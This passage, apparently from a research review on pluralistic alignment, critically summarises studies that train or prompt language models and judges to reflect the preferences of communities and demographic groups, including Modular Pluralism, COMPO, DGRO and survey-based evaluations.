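About half of the comments did not have even one matching sentence. But the measure may miss some of their influence. In *VITAL*, a benchmark of health questions, Shetty, Beheshti and colleagues (2025) noticed that the larger model sometimes packs several arguments into one sentence, which can lower the entailment scores.

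Shetty and colleagues also measured what share of the values relevant to a health situation appeared at each stage. The six comments together expressed 47.8% of them, but the final replies from eight instruction-tuned models expressed only 15% to 25%. Part of the drop occurs because six comments contain more sentences than one summary. Other values were already missing from the community models' comments. For a person considering donating their only kidney, neither the six comments nor the final reply mentioned personal autonomy or religious belief.

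Selecting a single comment avoids the problem of summarizing but gives the larger model more control, because its own assumptions about what Republicans think determine which comment represents them. If those assumptions are stereotyped, it may choose the most stereotyped comment, even if another small model has described the group more accurately.

### Better top answers, worse distributions

In 2025, Suh and colleagues retested Modular Pluralism on the 22 groups and contentious questions they used for SubPOP. It got the group's most common answer wrong on 55.6% of OpinionQA questions, compared with 72.7% for a prompted model. But its predicted answer distributions were further from the groups' actual ones than a uniform guess was, with a Wasserstein distance of 0.285 against 0.178. On the General Social Survey, its error was 55.2% and its distance was 0.279, against 0.208 for a uniform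 guess.

These results don't conflict, because a model can choose the right top answer and still be far too sure of it, as in the earlier example of the forum comment. Suppose a group splits 45%, 30%, 15% and 10% over four ordered answers, and a model puts 97% on the first answer and 1% on each of the others. The top answers match, but the Wasserstein distance, as a share of the length of the scale, is 0.28. A uniform guess is closer, at 0.20, even though it has no top answer.

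Suh and colleagues made this problem worse by how they combined the comments. They told each small model to answer as a member of the group, had GPT-3.5 select the best comment, and then read one distribution from GPT-3.5 after showing it that comment. Selecting a single comment does not correct an instruction-tuned model's overconfidence in one option.

Averaging the larger model's answers across all six comments might have done better. Suppose that, in the same example, three comments had led the model to the first answer, two to the second and one to the third. Even if the model had been completely certain each time, the average would have been 50%, 33%, 17% and 0%, at a distance of only 0.08. The retest therefore shows a weakness in selecting one comment, a method that Feng, Sorensen and colleagues had scored only on modal answers. It doesn't show how well averaging would match US groups.

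The prompted model identified the modal answer on only 27.3% of questions, about what guessing among four options would achieve. With the community models, accuracy rose to 44.4%, still well below the 56.4% that Feng, Sorensen and colleagues had reported for ChatGPT. The two studies used different samples of questions, which may account for some of the difference.

### The health benchmark

VITAL is a broader retest with the same six community models. Shetty and colleagues selected about 13,600 situations and 5,200 multiple-choice questions from earlier datasets because they concern health and invite disagreement. The questions about US groups come from OpinionQA, so the results are fairly comparable with the original ones. The table shows modal-answer match in percent.

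| Larger model | Original test, alone | Original test, with community models | VITAL, alone | VITAL, with community models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-13B, chat | 44.8 | 50.8 | 47.2 | 40.6 |
| ChatGPT | 53.1 | 56.4 | 54.5 | 48.7 |

On health questions, the community models made both larger models less accurate. The same was true of all eight instruction-tuned models in the study, which lost 0.4 to 12.7 points. News and Reddit posts about politics may contain little about organ donation or medical research, and a poorly informed comment can lead the larger model to a worse answer.

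All eight instruction-tuned models also covered a range of values better with a one-sentence instruction to reflect diverse perspectives than with Modular Pluralism, and seven of the eight did better with no special instruction. Shetty and colleagues warn that their measure favors long replies. ChatGPT's replies averaged 11.6 sentences with the diversity instruction and 5.2 when it summarized community comments.

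The system was more competitive at matching whole populations, where it averages distributions. It gave the best results in some cases, but base models without advisers often did better. ChatGPT's entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads its probability, rose from 0.32 to 1.06 on these questions when it used the community models, which helps explain the improvement. Averaging thus corrected much of its overconfidence, which could improve its scores even where the comments were uninformative.

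### Replacing trained models with prompted roles

If the benefit comes mainly from varied comments, the small models may not need training on community text. Shetty and colleagues tested this by assigning health-related roles, such as community health worker or environmental activist, to copies of Mistral-7B without this training. For each situation, GPT-4o chose the most relevant roles from a pool of 60. Comments from six roles expressed 44.2% of the relevant values, compared with 47.8% for the six trained community models. Comments from ten roles expressed 49.4%.

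Prompting therefore covered many values nearly as well as community training did. But a comment can mention a value without reflecting how any real community weighs it, so this result is weak evidence about whether a prompted role could predict a particular community's verdicts.

In *Pluralistic Alignment for Healthcare*, Zhong, Shetty and colleagues (2025) generated new characters for every question. Each character has a core value, an ethical framework, a duty, an emotion and a role in the situation. A "public health steward", for instance, might reason from collective well-being. The larger model then summarizes the characters' comments, selects one, or averages the resulting distributions, as in Modular Pluralism.

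Zhong and colleagues reran the original Modular Pluralism tests with Llama2-13B, using only the first 1,000 cases for selecting and for averaging. Generated characters raised value coverage from 22.2% to 30.0% and accuracy for a requested perspective from 34.5% to 37.7%. They also reduced the distance between the model's answers and the population's from 0.56 to 0.38.

The size of this advantage is uncertain. Modular Pluralism's distance in the rerun was about twice the highest average that Feng, Sorensen and colleagues had reported for their system with Llama2-13B, and its accuracy was much lower than in the original tests. The character-based system also used newer models. DeepSeek-R1 invented the characters, and DeepSeek-V3 was among the models that wrote their comments.

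*VISPA* (Zheng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) replaced the community models with changes to a single model's internal activity. The system picks the six most relevant of 31 values, such as tradition or fairness. For each value, it adds a learned vector to the model's hidden states (the lists of numbers the model computes while processing text) and has the model write a comment. On the same tests, this gave 30.3% coverage, 37.3% accuracy and a distance of 0.25. Zheng and colleagues report the same figures for Modular Pluralism as Zhong and colleagues, so these aren't a second check on that method's performance.

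### Demographic Pluralism

*Demographic Pluralism*, from a team at Amazon, keeps the averaging step but replaces six broad communities with many narrow groups. It doesn't need community text or survey answers for training. For a given country and survey question, it works as follows.

1. A language model decides whether education, religion or ethnicity is relevant to the question. Age and gender are always included.
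2. The system lists every combination of these traits and estimates its share of the population by multiplying public figures for each trait. It then removes impossible and implausible combinations.
3. Mistral-7B-Instruct writes a short description of a typical member of each group, followed by several different opinions that such people might hold.
4. A second language model reads one opinion at a time and gives a probability for each survey answer. The system averages these distributions within each group, then across groups.

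Suppose a country is 40% university-educated and 60% Christian. The system would estimate that 0.40 × 0.60 = 24% of the population is both. The estimate is wrong if education and religion are related, but most countries lack figures for every combination. A typical question in GlobalOpinionQA produced 16 groups and 44 opinions, though the averages were about twice as high.

The team compared the method with Modular Pluralism on all 28,763 question-country pairs. They then repeated the comparison on a random 57% of the questions, which left the rest for training rival methods such as Cao and colleagues'. The table shows the average Jensen-Shannon distance.

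| Model giving the answers | All questions, country named | All questions, Modular Pluralism | All questions, Demographic Pluralism | Subset, Modular Pluralism | Subset, Demographic Pluralism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.322 | 0.329 | 0.287 | 0.305 | 0.292 |
| Phi-3.5 | 0.418 | 0.337 | 0.267 | 0.316 | 0.272 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.391 | 0.355 | 0.268 | 0.308 | 0.270 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.408 | 0.337 | 0.276 | 0.315 | 0.281 |

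Demographic Pluralism was closer to the survey answers in every comparison. With Mistral-7B, just naming the country also did slightly better than Modular Pluralism on the full set, so the six trained advisers didn't help there.

The size of the lead is less clear, since it was 13% to 25% on all questions but only 4% to 14% on the subset. Modular Pluralism's distance was 0.02 to 0.05 lower on the subset, while the scores of the other methods in both tests changed by less than 0.006. A random choice of questions shouldn't help one method so much more than the others, so the two runs of Modular Pluralism may have differed in some other way.

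The variety of opinions within each group mattered. The team calculated real answer distributions for 79% of the groups from individual responses to the original surveys. Qwen2.5-7B's average distance from these distributions was 0.267 with several opinions per group and 0.381 with only one. The improvement therefore also appeared within the groups and wasn't just a result of errors canceling out in the national average.

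Weighting groups by population worked slightly worse than weighting them equally for all four models on GlobalOpinionQA, by 0.008 or less. The team found that predictions tended to be less accurate for groups with larger weights, so weighting by population gave the less accurate ones more influence. A system with more accurate group predictions could still benefit from population weights.

The generated opinions can also be implausible. In one published example, a Belgian character says that Germany has too little influence in the European Union because countries with larger populations overshadow it, although Germany has the largest population in the EU. The opinion still adds probability to an answer that some Belgians may choose. Using the larger Qwen3-32B instead of Mistral-7B to write the opinions made them more varied but the predictions slightly worse, with the distance on GlobalOpinionQA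 rising from 0.268 to 0.279.

The team acknowledges that the method can reproduce stereotypes and that its plausibility filter may remove real minorities. The method also depends on public population figures, which exist for countries but usually not for an online forum or a local association, so such a community would still have to supply its own writing or answers.

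## What happens when a judge is trained on a community's own verdicts?

Many communities produce verdicts on texts. Forum members vote on comments, survey participants rate chatbot replies, and users pick the better of two answers. These verdicts are the data closest to a judge's task, but only three of the five studies in this section tested judging. Those three measured how well a model or scoring rule picks the text that people, or a model standing in for them, prefer. Two of the three also trained models to write text. The remaining two studies tested only the text that models wrote.

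### A community label in the Bradley-Terry loss

Kumar, Park and colleagues (2024), in *COMPO*, trained reward models on votes from Reddit forums. (The title is short for "community preference optimization".) They changed the usual training in only one way, by putting the forum's name in front of the question and the response. If f(r, x, y) is the score of response y to question x in forum r, and the forum preferred y₁ to y₂, the loss is

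−log σ( f(r, x, y₁) − f(r, x, y₂) ).

The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns the score gap into the Bradley-Terry probability that the forum prefers y₁.

Suppose r/AskHistorians and r/History vote on the same two answers to why Rome fell, and r/AskHistorians prefers a long answer that cites its sources while r/History prefers a short, funny one. Early in training, the model might score the long answer 1.4 and the short one 0.6 for r/AskHistorians. The gap of 0.8 gives a 69% probability that the forum prefers the long answer, and a loss of 0.37. The remaining 31% sets the size of the correction, which raises the long answer's score and lowers the short one's. Later in training, each forum's preferred answer might lead by 2, which gives it a probability of 88% and a loss of 0.13.

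Without the forum's name, the model must use the same gap for both forums. Any gap that lowers the loss for one forum raises it by more for the other, so the best gap is 0. The model then predicts 50% for both forums, with a loss of 0.69 on each.

The community's name helps the model compare answers only if the model learns that particular features, such as citations or jokes, are worth more in some communities than in others. If the model added three points to every score in r/AskHistorians, the gap between any two answers there would stay the same.

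### From upvotes to training pairs

Kumar and colleagues built their dataset, COMPRED, from 187 forums on five topics: science, finance, history, politics, and gender and sexuality. The forums within a topic often receive similar questions but differ in values or rules. The training set contains 1,371,271 pairs of comments, about half of them from the gender and sexuality forums.

A comment's vote count depends partly on how long it has been visible. To allow for this, Kumar and colleagues count one comment as preferred to another only if it was posted later and received at least twice as many upvotes. Suppose a thread has a comment from 9 a.m. with 40 upvotes, one from noon with 90 and one from 2 p.m. with 30. The noon comment counts as preferred to the 9 a.m. comment because it came later and has 2.25 times as many upvotes. Neither earlier comment counts as preferred to the 2 p.m. comment,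 which had less time to collect votes, so the thread supplies one pair.

The team kept only direct replies to posts that ask a question, and at most five pairs per thread. They dropped pairs in which one comment had more than five times as many sentences as the other, which limits how much a judge can gain by favoring length.

These rules make the labels cleaner but leave out close calls. The labels also don't capture disagreement within a forum, because Reddit publishes vote totals but not individual votes. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that they treat each forum as if all its members had the same preferences.

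### How much the forum's name adds

The reward models were versions of Llama-2-7B. The table shows pairwise accuracy in percent on held-out pairs.

| Topic | Forums | Training pairs | Without forum name | With forum name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 71 | 160,854 | 66.1 | 66.2 |
| Finance | 11 | 232,306 | 65.7 | 66.0 |
| History | 5 | 28,645 | 64.1 | 65.2 |
| Politics | 63 | 242,485 | 63.4 | 64.2 |
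| Gender and sexuality | 37 | 706,981 | 63.3 | 64.5 |

The name raised accuracy on every topic, but by no more than 1.2 points. In politics, the model without names was already 13.4 points above chance, and adding the names brought this to 14.2. The 1.1-point gain for history is especially uncertain because it amounts to about eight of only 714 test pairs. Most of what the models learned did not depend on the name, as with the country names in Cao and colleagues' survey training.

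One possible reason is that the question often reveals the forum. A question about a 401(k) plan, for example, is more likely to come from an American finance forum than from a British one. Kumar and colleagues tested this explanation on their text generators by training a classifier to guess the forum from the question. The forum's name helped less when the classifier was more confident, but the effect was small. They estimated that raising the classifier's confidence in the right forum from 10% to 90% lowers the odds that the name helps by only about 5%. The data also contain little direct evidence of disagreement between forums, because each pair of comments comes from one forum and the model rarely sees two forums vote on the same pair, as in the example about Rome.

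### Text written for the right and the wrong forum

For their main experiment, Kumar and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B to write comments, first with SFT on the preferred comments and then with DPO on the pairs. They put the forum's name in front of each question. GPT-4 saw the forum's name and two generated comments and chose the one it judged likely to get more upvotes there. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4 chose the comment from the first model named in each heading.

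| Topic | COMPO against DPO without names | Right name against wrong name | DPO without names against SFT with names | COMPO against SFT with names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 55.6 | 55.8 | 57.4 | 57.4 |
| Finance | 56.7 | 52.2 | 58.2 | 58.4 |
| History | 62.3 | 56.2 | 65.4 | 64.8 |
| Politics | 59.7 | 58.8 | 61.4 | 62.0 |
| Gender and sexuality | 55.0 | 54.0 | 56.2 | 56.2 |

The second column shows the wrong-subreddit control, in which the same trained model answered each question twice, once under the right subreddit's name and once under the name of a random subreddit on the same topic. GPT-4 preferred the answer given under the right name in all five topics, most clearly in politics. The name therefore changes the model's answers in a direction that GPT-4 associates with the subreddit.

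The last two columns are less favorable. When both DPO models faced the same opponent, the one with forum names did almost no better than the one without, and in history it did slightly worse. Its advantage appears mainly when GPT-4 compares the two directly. A direct comparison may reveal small differences in tone that matter less against a weaker opponent. GPT-4 may also favor comments that fit its stereotype of a forum, since its prompt includes the forum's name.

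The human evaluation partly addresses this concern. Kumar and colleagues could not recruit enough forum members, so they looked for Reddit users with similar traits, such as women for r/AskWomen and conservatives for r/Conservative. Of these raters, 58% used the forum at least occasionally and 13% used it daily. The others spent five to ten minutes reading it first. For each of 239 questions from eight forums, three raters predicted which of two responses would get more upvotes.

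Raters chose COMPO's response 46.5% of the time and the response from DPO without names 37.1% of the time, and called the rest ties. The lead was largest in r/Conservative, at 50.6% to 27.6%, while results were mixed in the history forums. Some of the overall lead may be unrelated to the community, because raters flagged 18.8% of the DPO responses as gibberish or repetitive, compared with 14.2% of COMPO's. Agreement among raters was modest, at 0.36 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This figure may be somewhat high, because when more than three people had rated a batch, the team kept the three who agreed most.

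### Communities without preference labels

Some communities have no usable record of which of two replies they prefer. Asking members for their preferences can be expensive, and in a support group for people with eating disorders it may also distress them. *Density-Guided Response Optimization* (Gerard and Volkova, 2026) instead infers preferences from the replies a community has posted and left in place. It assumes that a good reply resembles the replies members gave in similar situations.

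The method, DGRO for short, works with embeddings of the texts, as GPO does. To score a new reply, it finds the 150 past conversations most similar to the current one and measures the distance from the new reply to each of the replies they received. The score is

log( (1/k) Σ exp( −dᵢ² / 2b² ) ),

where dᵢ is the distance to past reply i, k is the number of past replies, and b sets how quickly a reply's influence fades with distance.

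Suppose there are three past replies, and one candidate lies at distances of 0.5b, 1b and 1b from them. The terms are 0.88, 0.61 and 0.61, which average 0.70. A second candidate, at distances of 1.5b, 2b and 2b, averages 0.20. The first candidate lies in a denser region, so DGRO treats it as preferred. The pair can then serve as a training example for DPO.

Gerard and Volkova tested this rule as a judge on pairs of replies from seven Reddit forums, where votes show which reply members preferred. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which each method picked the preferred reply. "All conversations" uses 1,000 random replies from the forum instead of replies from similar conversations. The last column gives results for a reward model that others had trained on human preferences.

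| Forum | All conversations | Similar conversations | Trained reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| r/AskHR | 68 | 71 | 75 |
| r/AskBaking | 53 | 60 | 65 |
| r/AskCulinary | 51 | 57 | 72 |
| r/AskHistorians | 60 | 72 | 74 |
| r/ChangeMyView | 57 | 61 | 68 |
| r/AskSocialScience | 59 | 64 | 80 |
| r/AskScienceFiction | 49 | 65 | 72 |
| Average | 57 | 64 | 72 |

Without any labels, the rule achieved about two thirds of the trained model's advantage over chance. Restricting the rule to similar conversations mattered because a typical reply about bread is a poor guide to answering a question about knives.

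Whether the rule measures acceptance by a community is less clear. In this test, the pool of past replies included those members had voted down as well as those they had voted up, so a high score means that a reply is typical of the forum. Typical replies may win votes simply because they are on topic or reasonably long. Gerard and Volkova argue against such a fixed bias by showing that accuracy rises when the vote is more lopsided. But if voters everywhere prefer replies that stay on topic, a rule that favors those replies would also do best on lopsided votes. Scoring one forum's replies against another forum's past conversations would separate the two explanations, but the paper doesn't report such a test.

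Gerard and Volkova then used DGRO to train Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, to write replies for eating disorder communities on Reddit, Twitter and specialized forums, and for Russian-language groups on the social network VK that document a conflict. Three commercial language models compared its replies with those of other models for relevance and authenticity. They chose the DGRO model's replies over an untuned model's in 72% to 81% of comparisons, but over those of a model trained with SFT on the same community's text in only 54% to 58%. For the Reddit community, the paper's text gives the figure against the SFT model as 58.8%, while its results table gives 53.8%. On 200 examples, the language models' verdicts matched the majority of three human experts 78% of the time.

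Authenticity is a risky target for these communities, because a reply can sound exactly like a member and still encourage harmful behavior. Gerard and Volkova say that DGRO reproduces harmful norms along with harmless ones, and that people can manipulate it through coordinated activity. They recommend using it to study communities, not as a deployment-ready system. DGRO also ranks replies when none of them is suitable. In one case, where a member was discussing whether pharmacies' own versions of the weight-loss drug semaglutide were safe, it gave the higher rank to a sentence defining the keto diet.

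### Ratings from political, gender and ethnic groups

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) collected ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany whose gender, age, ethnicity and politics they knew, which vote totals don't show. Each person rated five chatbot responses to prompts about gender. They scored each response on five-point scales for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, giving 27,375 ratings in total.

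The groups differed on some qualities. According to the paper, men rated responses as 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44% higher on emotional awareness than White participants did. These percentages are differences in odds, not in the ratings themselves. If a woman had a 50% chance of agreeing that a response was toxic, an otherwise similar man would have an estimated chance of about 45%. Members of the same group also disagreed often. Agreement on toxicity within each group was between 0.33 and 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement.

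Ali and colleagues then used DPO to train separate models on equal numbers of ratings from women and men, liberals and conservatives, and White and Black participants. They repeated this with seven base models of 1 to 14 billion parameters. The trained models write text rather than judge it. GPT-4o-mini scored their outputs for toxicity from 0 to 1 and marked each as emotionally aware (1) or not (0).

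Pooled over the seven base models, models trained on liberals' ratings produced outputs that scored 0.049 higher on emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives' ratings. The difference between training on White and Black participants' ratings was 0.046. Training on women's ratings gave toxicity scores 0.035 lower than training on men's. All three differences were statistically significant, but they may partly reflect the individual raters in each group rather than traits the group shares.

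Two of these results seem backwards, since Black and conservative participants had given higher ratings for emotional awareness. A likely explanation is that generous raters accept more responses as emotionally aware, so training on their ratings puts less pressure on a model to improve. The scores also come from a single outside judge, GPT-4o-mini, and its low score for a model trained on Black participants' ratings doesn't mean that Black readers would find the model's replies less aware. Ali and colleagues show that the source of the ratings has a small, measurable effect on a model's writing, but they did not ask members of each group whether the model trained on their group's ratings suited them better.

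### Combining ratings that disagree

Raters disagreed on 85% of the responses in this study, so the team compared five ways to handle conflicting ratings, using the five-point toxicity ratings from all groups combined. The table shows how much each one changed GPT-4o-mini's toxicity scores relative to the untrained models.

| Treatment of conflicting ratings | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating as a separate example | −0.242 |
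| Average the ratings and round | −0.229 |
| Use the most common rating | −0.158 |
| Use one rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous responses | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 53% more than majority voting did, and Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information. Averaging, like majority voting, leaves one label per response, yet it came within 0.013 of keeping every rating. The benefit therefore seems to come from letting dissenting ratings affect the label, not from showing the model each rating separately. For example, if three people rate a response 2, 2 and 5 for toxicity, the majority label is 2, which ignores the third rating, while the average is 3.

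Requiring unanimity did worst partly because it left only about 260 of the 1,761 responses, since raters disagreed on the other 85%. More detailed ratings also helped. Reducing the same five-point ratings to three points weakened the effect to −0.225, and reducing them to agree or disagree weakened it to −0.198, although the last version also discarded neutral ratings.

All these figures measure how much less toxic the models' writing became by GPT-4o-mini's standard. A community that tolerates rough language might not want the largest reduction, so the ranking of the five options could change if the goal were to match the raters.

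### Judges that report the split

A judge can also give its verdict as a percentage. In *Judging with Confidence*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) trained judges to read two responses and state the probability that a random member of a target population would prefer the second. Such a judge could meet the definition of distributional pluralism.

The first of the two methods needs several votes on each pair of responses. If seven of ten people prefer the second response, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the judge to output 0.7.

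The second method needs only one vote per pair and uses reinforcement learning. The judge writes a probability p, and the vote y is 1 if the person preferred the second response and 0 otherwise. The judge's reward is

1 − (p − y)².

This is the Brier score, a standard measure of forecasts, turned into a reward. On any one pair the judge would do best by writing 0 or 1, but it doesn't know how that person will vote. If a share q of the population prefers the second response, the expected reward is

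1 − q(1 − p)² − (1 − q)p².

Let p be the probability a judge gives to an option and q the share of the community that prefers it. The judge's average score has slope 2(q − p) with respect to p, so it is highest when p = q. With q = 0.7, a judge that always answers 1 scores 0.70 on average, one that answers 0.5 scores 0.75, and one that answers 0.7 scores 0.79. A judge can therefore learn the size of a split from single votes, provided it sees enough similar pairs.

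Li and colleagues trained Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B with both methods, using 50,000 votes for each. SFT used 5,000 pairs with ten votes each, and reinforcement learning used 50,000 pairs with one vote each. The table shows the mean squared error of the predicted shares and the percentage of pairs on which the judge agreed with the majority. For the "Rescaled" results, the researchers took the untrained judge's probabilities for the answers "A" and "B" and made them less extreme, using a single constant fitted to other data.

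| Method | Gemma, error | Gemma, agreement | Qwen, error | Qwen, agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, states a probability | 0.126 | 77.7 | 0.182 | 67.2 |
| Untrained, rescaled | 0.084 | 80.7 | 0.117 | 74.0 |
| SFT on ten votes per pair | 0.097 | 83.1 | 0.114 | 82.6 |
| Reinforcement learning on single votes | 0.076 | 87.1 | 0.089 | 85.8 |

Reinforcement learning did best on both measures. Li and colleagues attribute this to the larger variety of pairs, which is plausible, but the training method differed as well as the data. Much of Gemma's improvement in error was possible without changing its weights. Rescaling corrected its overconfidence and brought its error down to 0.084, lower than SFT did. But training improved agreement with the majority, which requires better verdicts, much more than rescaling did.

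Even the best judge's predictions typically missed by about 28 percentage points (the square root of its 0.076 error). Each target share came from only ten votes, but the resulting sampling noise can account for at most 0.025 of the error.

Training also made the judges less sensitive to the order of the two responses. Before training, Qwen gave the same verdict in 50% of cases when the responses were swapped. After reinforcement learning, it did so in 90%. The training data helped by including every pair in both orders.

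The votes came from Gemini-2.5-Flash, a Google model, rather than from people, and the model answered each time with a randomly chosen persona. The judges therefore learned the spread of one model's answers, and persona prompts often exaggerate or misplace real differences between groups. Li and colleagues also tested their judges on about 1,000 pairs, each labeled by three people. The version of Gemma trained with the Brier reward agreed with the human majority on 73.2% of the pairs, compared with 66.5% for GPT-4. That test used majority votes, so it doesn't show whether the predicted vote shares match those of a human population. The method would also work with a community's real votes, including a forum's if the platform recorded each member's choice.

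### What people had to choose between

All these methods depend on the texts that people compared. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) shows how much this can matter. If every response to someone grieving gives secular advice, a religious reader and a secular reader may vote the same way, and a judge can't learn from their votes that the religious reader would have preferred a mention of faith. In the Bradley-Terry loss, a quality that both responses share cancels out of the difference between their scores, just as a constant bonus for a forum does.

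The team surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, using nationally representative samples. Participants chose among responses that the researchers had written or selected to differ on two dimensions from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from security to self-expression. People in every country varied widely on both. The researchers then had 21 language models answer the same prompts. In English, almost all the responses leaned toward secular and self-expressive values, a range that covered only 41% of the participants' preferences.

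Developers usually create the choices for a preference dataset by drawing several responses independently from one or more models. Sets of four responses drawn this way included at least one traditional response only 15% of the time on average. When Zhang and colleagues instead asked one model to write four responses at once that represent diverse values, the figure rose to 60%. They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of response makes another of the same kind less likely.

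To test the effect on training, the researchers tried to steer two Llama models toward each end of the two dimensions. They used prompts from PRISM and had a GPT-4o judge choose the response that better fitted the target value. With independently drawn responses, the fine-tuned models beat the originals only about half the time, even when the responses came from 21 different models. With the more varied responses from a single model, they won about 70% to 90% of comparisons. The same GPT-4o judge chose the training responses and scored the results, so the comparison between sampling methods is fair, but the win rates measure agreement with GPT-4o's idea of each value and not with any group of people.

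Zhang and colleagues used this kind of sampling to build the Community Alignment dataset, which contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. About two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. A typical participant made 67 comparisons, against 19 in PRISM, and wrote a reason for many of them. For 2,582 prompts, at least ten people judged the same set of responses. Testing a judge that predicts vote shares requires this overlap, because one vote per prompt can't show how divided people are. The researchers also published subsets for each country balanced by age, gender and ethnicity. They did not train a judge or a text generator on the dataset's human choices, so the paper doesn't show how well a model could learn a country's preferences from them.

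## Does the tuned model learn the group's views or something else?

A judge can perform better after training on a community's data without having learned the community's views. It may have learned the habits of the people who supplied the data, or only the majority's view. The people who supplied the data may also differ from the rest of the community. Researchers have studied the learning of individual habits in models that rate texts, but the main experiments on the loss of minority views and on unrepresentative raters trained models to write text.

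### Learning the raters instead of the group

Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, trained Llama 3 8B to predict the rating a particular person gave a text. They replaced the model's usual output with a layer that chooses a rating, a design borrowed from reward models, so this is a direct test of judging. The five datasets, drawn from four earlier studies, contain ratings by US annotators.

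| Task | Texts | Annotators | Ratings | Ratings per annotator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intimacy of tweets | 1,993 | 261 | 12,516 | 48 |
| Offensiveness of Reddit comments | 1,500 | 262 | 13,036 | 50 |
| Politeness of emails | 3,718 | 506 | 25,042 | 49 |
| Safety of chatbot conversations | 350 | 104 | 36,050 | 347 |
| Sentiment of tweets | 14,071 | 1,481 | 60,654 | 41 |

Orlikowski and colleagues trained four versions of the model on different inputs: the text alone; the text with the annotator's age, gender, race and education; the text with an ID number for the annotator; and all of these together. They trained each version 30 times per task and plotted the average scores without listing them.

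The first test used new texts rated by the same annotators as in training. Adding the four traits improved the predictions on all five tasks, but adding the annotator's ID improved them much more. Once a model had the ID, the traits made no substantial difference.

A further test used new annotators, including 53 people who rated intimacy and 297 who rated sentiment. An annotator's ID number can't help with someone the model has never seen, but age or education should help if the model has learned how these traits relate to ratings. Models given these traits did almost no better than models given only the text.

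To explain the difference, Orlikowski and colleagues compared annotators whose combination of traits was unique in the data with annotators who shared theirs with many others. In the offensiveness data, 17 annotators were White women in their fifties with a college degree, but only one was a Black man in his sixties with a college degree. A description that fits one person works like an ID number, so the model can learn that person's habits without learning anything about Black men or people in their sixties. The gains were largest for annotators with unique descriptions, while those with common ones showed no consistent or substantial gain.

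Learning how individual annotators rate is still useful if the same people will keep giving the verdicts. On texts that divided the annotators, the models that used annotator ID numbers came closest to the real spread of ratings. A judge trained this way could represent a fixed panel of moderators, including their disagreements, but it would have little basis for predicting how other members of the community would vote.

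Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations*, reach a more favorable conclusion about traits. They described annotators in more detail, adding political ideology and sexuality, among other things. Their method also makes annotators' representations more similar when they give a text the same label and less similar when they disagree. It predicted individual labels with an F1 score (a measure that combines false alarms and misses, where 1 is perfect) of 0.725 on hate speech and 0.645 on toxicity. The best model without traits scored 0.608 and 0.543.

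However, Zhang and Çöltekin tested only on new texts, so most of the annotators in the test had also supplied training labels. A longer list of traits is more likely to single out one person. The comparison models were also weak. One learned only the majority's label for each text, and the other had to learn a separate output layer for each of more than 2,000 annotators, often from 20 labels or fewer. The results are therefore what one would expect if the model used the traits to identify individual annotators, and ruling that out would require a test on new annotators.

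### Why survey averages give a better result

Suh and colleagues trained on survey averages and found large improvements, even for groups whose labels were missing from the training data. This seems to contradict the finding that models learn little from traits, but the two studies predicted different things. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, explain the difference by dividing a person's verdict into three parts:

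verdict = general view of the text + shift for the person's group + individual remainder.

A group's traits can help predict the group's shift but not the remainder. Averaging over n people divides the squared error from the remainder by n and leaves the group's shift unchanged.

Suppose 50% of men and 56% of women find a comment offensive. A model that ignores gender predicts 53% for everyone, and one that uses it predicts 50% for men and 56% for women. Using gender lowers the average squared error on individual yes-or-no verdicts from 0.2491 to 0.2482, or about 0.4%. When the same predictions are used to estimate the share of 1,000 women who find the comment offensive, using gender lowers the squared error from 0.00115 to 0.00025, or 78%.

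Real differences between groups are similarly small. Wang and colleagues examined three collections of offensiveness and safety ratings, including the sources of two datasets used in *Beyond Demographics*. No single annotator trait explained more than 6.2% of the variation in ratings of the same text. Overall agreement was 63% to 71%, and two annotators from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two from different groups.

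Wang and colleagues then trained four models of 3 to 9 billion parameters to judge whether a given annotator would find a text offensive. The table shows averages over the models and datasets. Higher balanced accuracy and lower squared error are better.

| What the model predicts | Text only | With traits | With traits and reasoning about them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual verdicts (balanced accuracy) | 0.583 | 0.580 | 0.565 |
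| Group averages (squared error) | 0.198 | 0.179 | 0.181 |
| Population averages (squared error) | 0.120 | 0.095 | 0.075 |

Giving the model the annotators' traits didn't help it predict individuals' verdicts, but it reduced the error for groups by about 10% and for the whole population by up to 38%. The population result needs a different explanation, because the average verdict of all annotators doesn't depend on the traits of any one of them. A model given only the text tends to give the same answer for every annotator, so its yes-or-no answers average near 0% or 100%. Describing the annotators makes the answers vary, which moves the average toward the middle even if the model gets the differences between groups wrong.

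Other results in the study support this explanation. For 37.1% of the texts, the text-only models predicted that fewer than 10% of people would be offended, but this was true of only 16.8%. Adding traits brought the predicted share down to 26.9%, and adding reasoning to 25.6%. For two models, Wang and colleagues also replaced the predicted group shifts with shifts predicted for random other texts, and the final predictions did not become consistently worse. Part of the improvement on averages therefore comes from correcting overconfidence rather than from knowledge of the groups.

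The models tuned on survey data are less likely to have learned the views of particular individuals, because their training data contained only group averages and the improvement carried over to a survey of different people. But Suh and colleagues' group-label test and Cao and colleagues' wrong-country test suggest that the models learned mainly how people in general answer and, to a smaller extent, how broad groups differ. Neither kind of knowledge helps much in predicting a single member's verdict.

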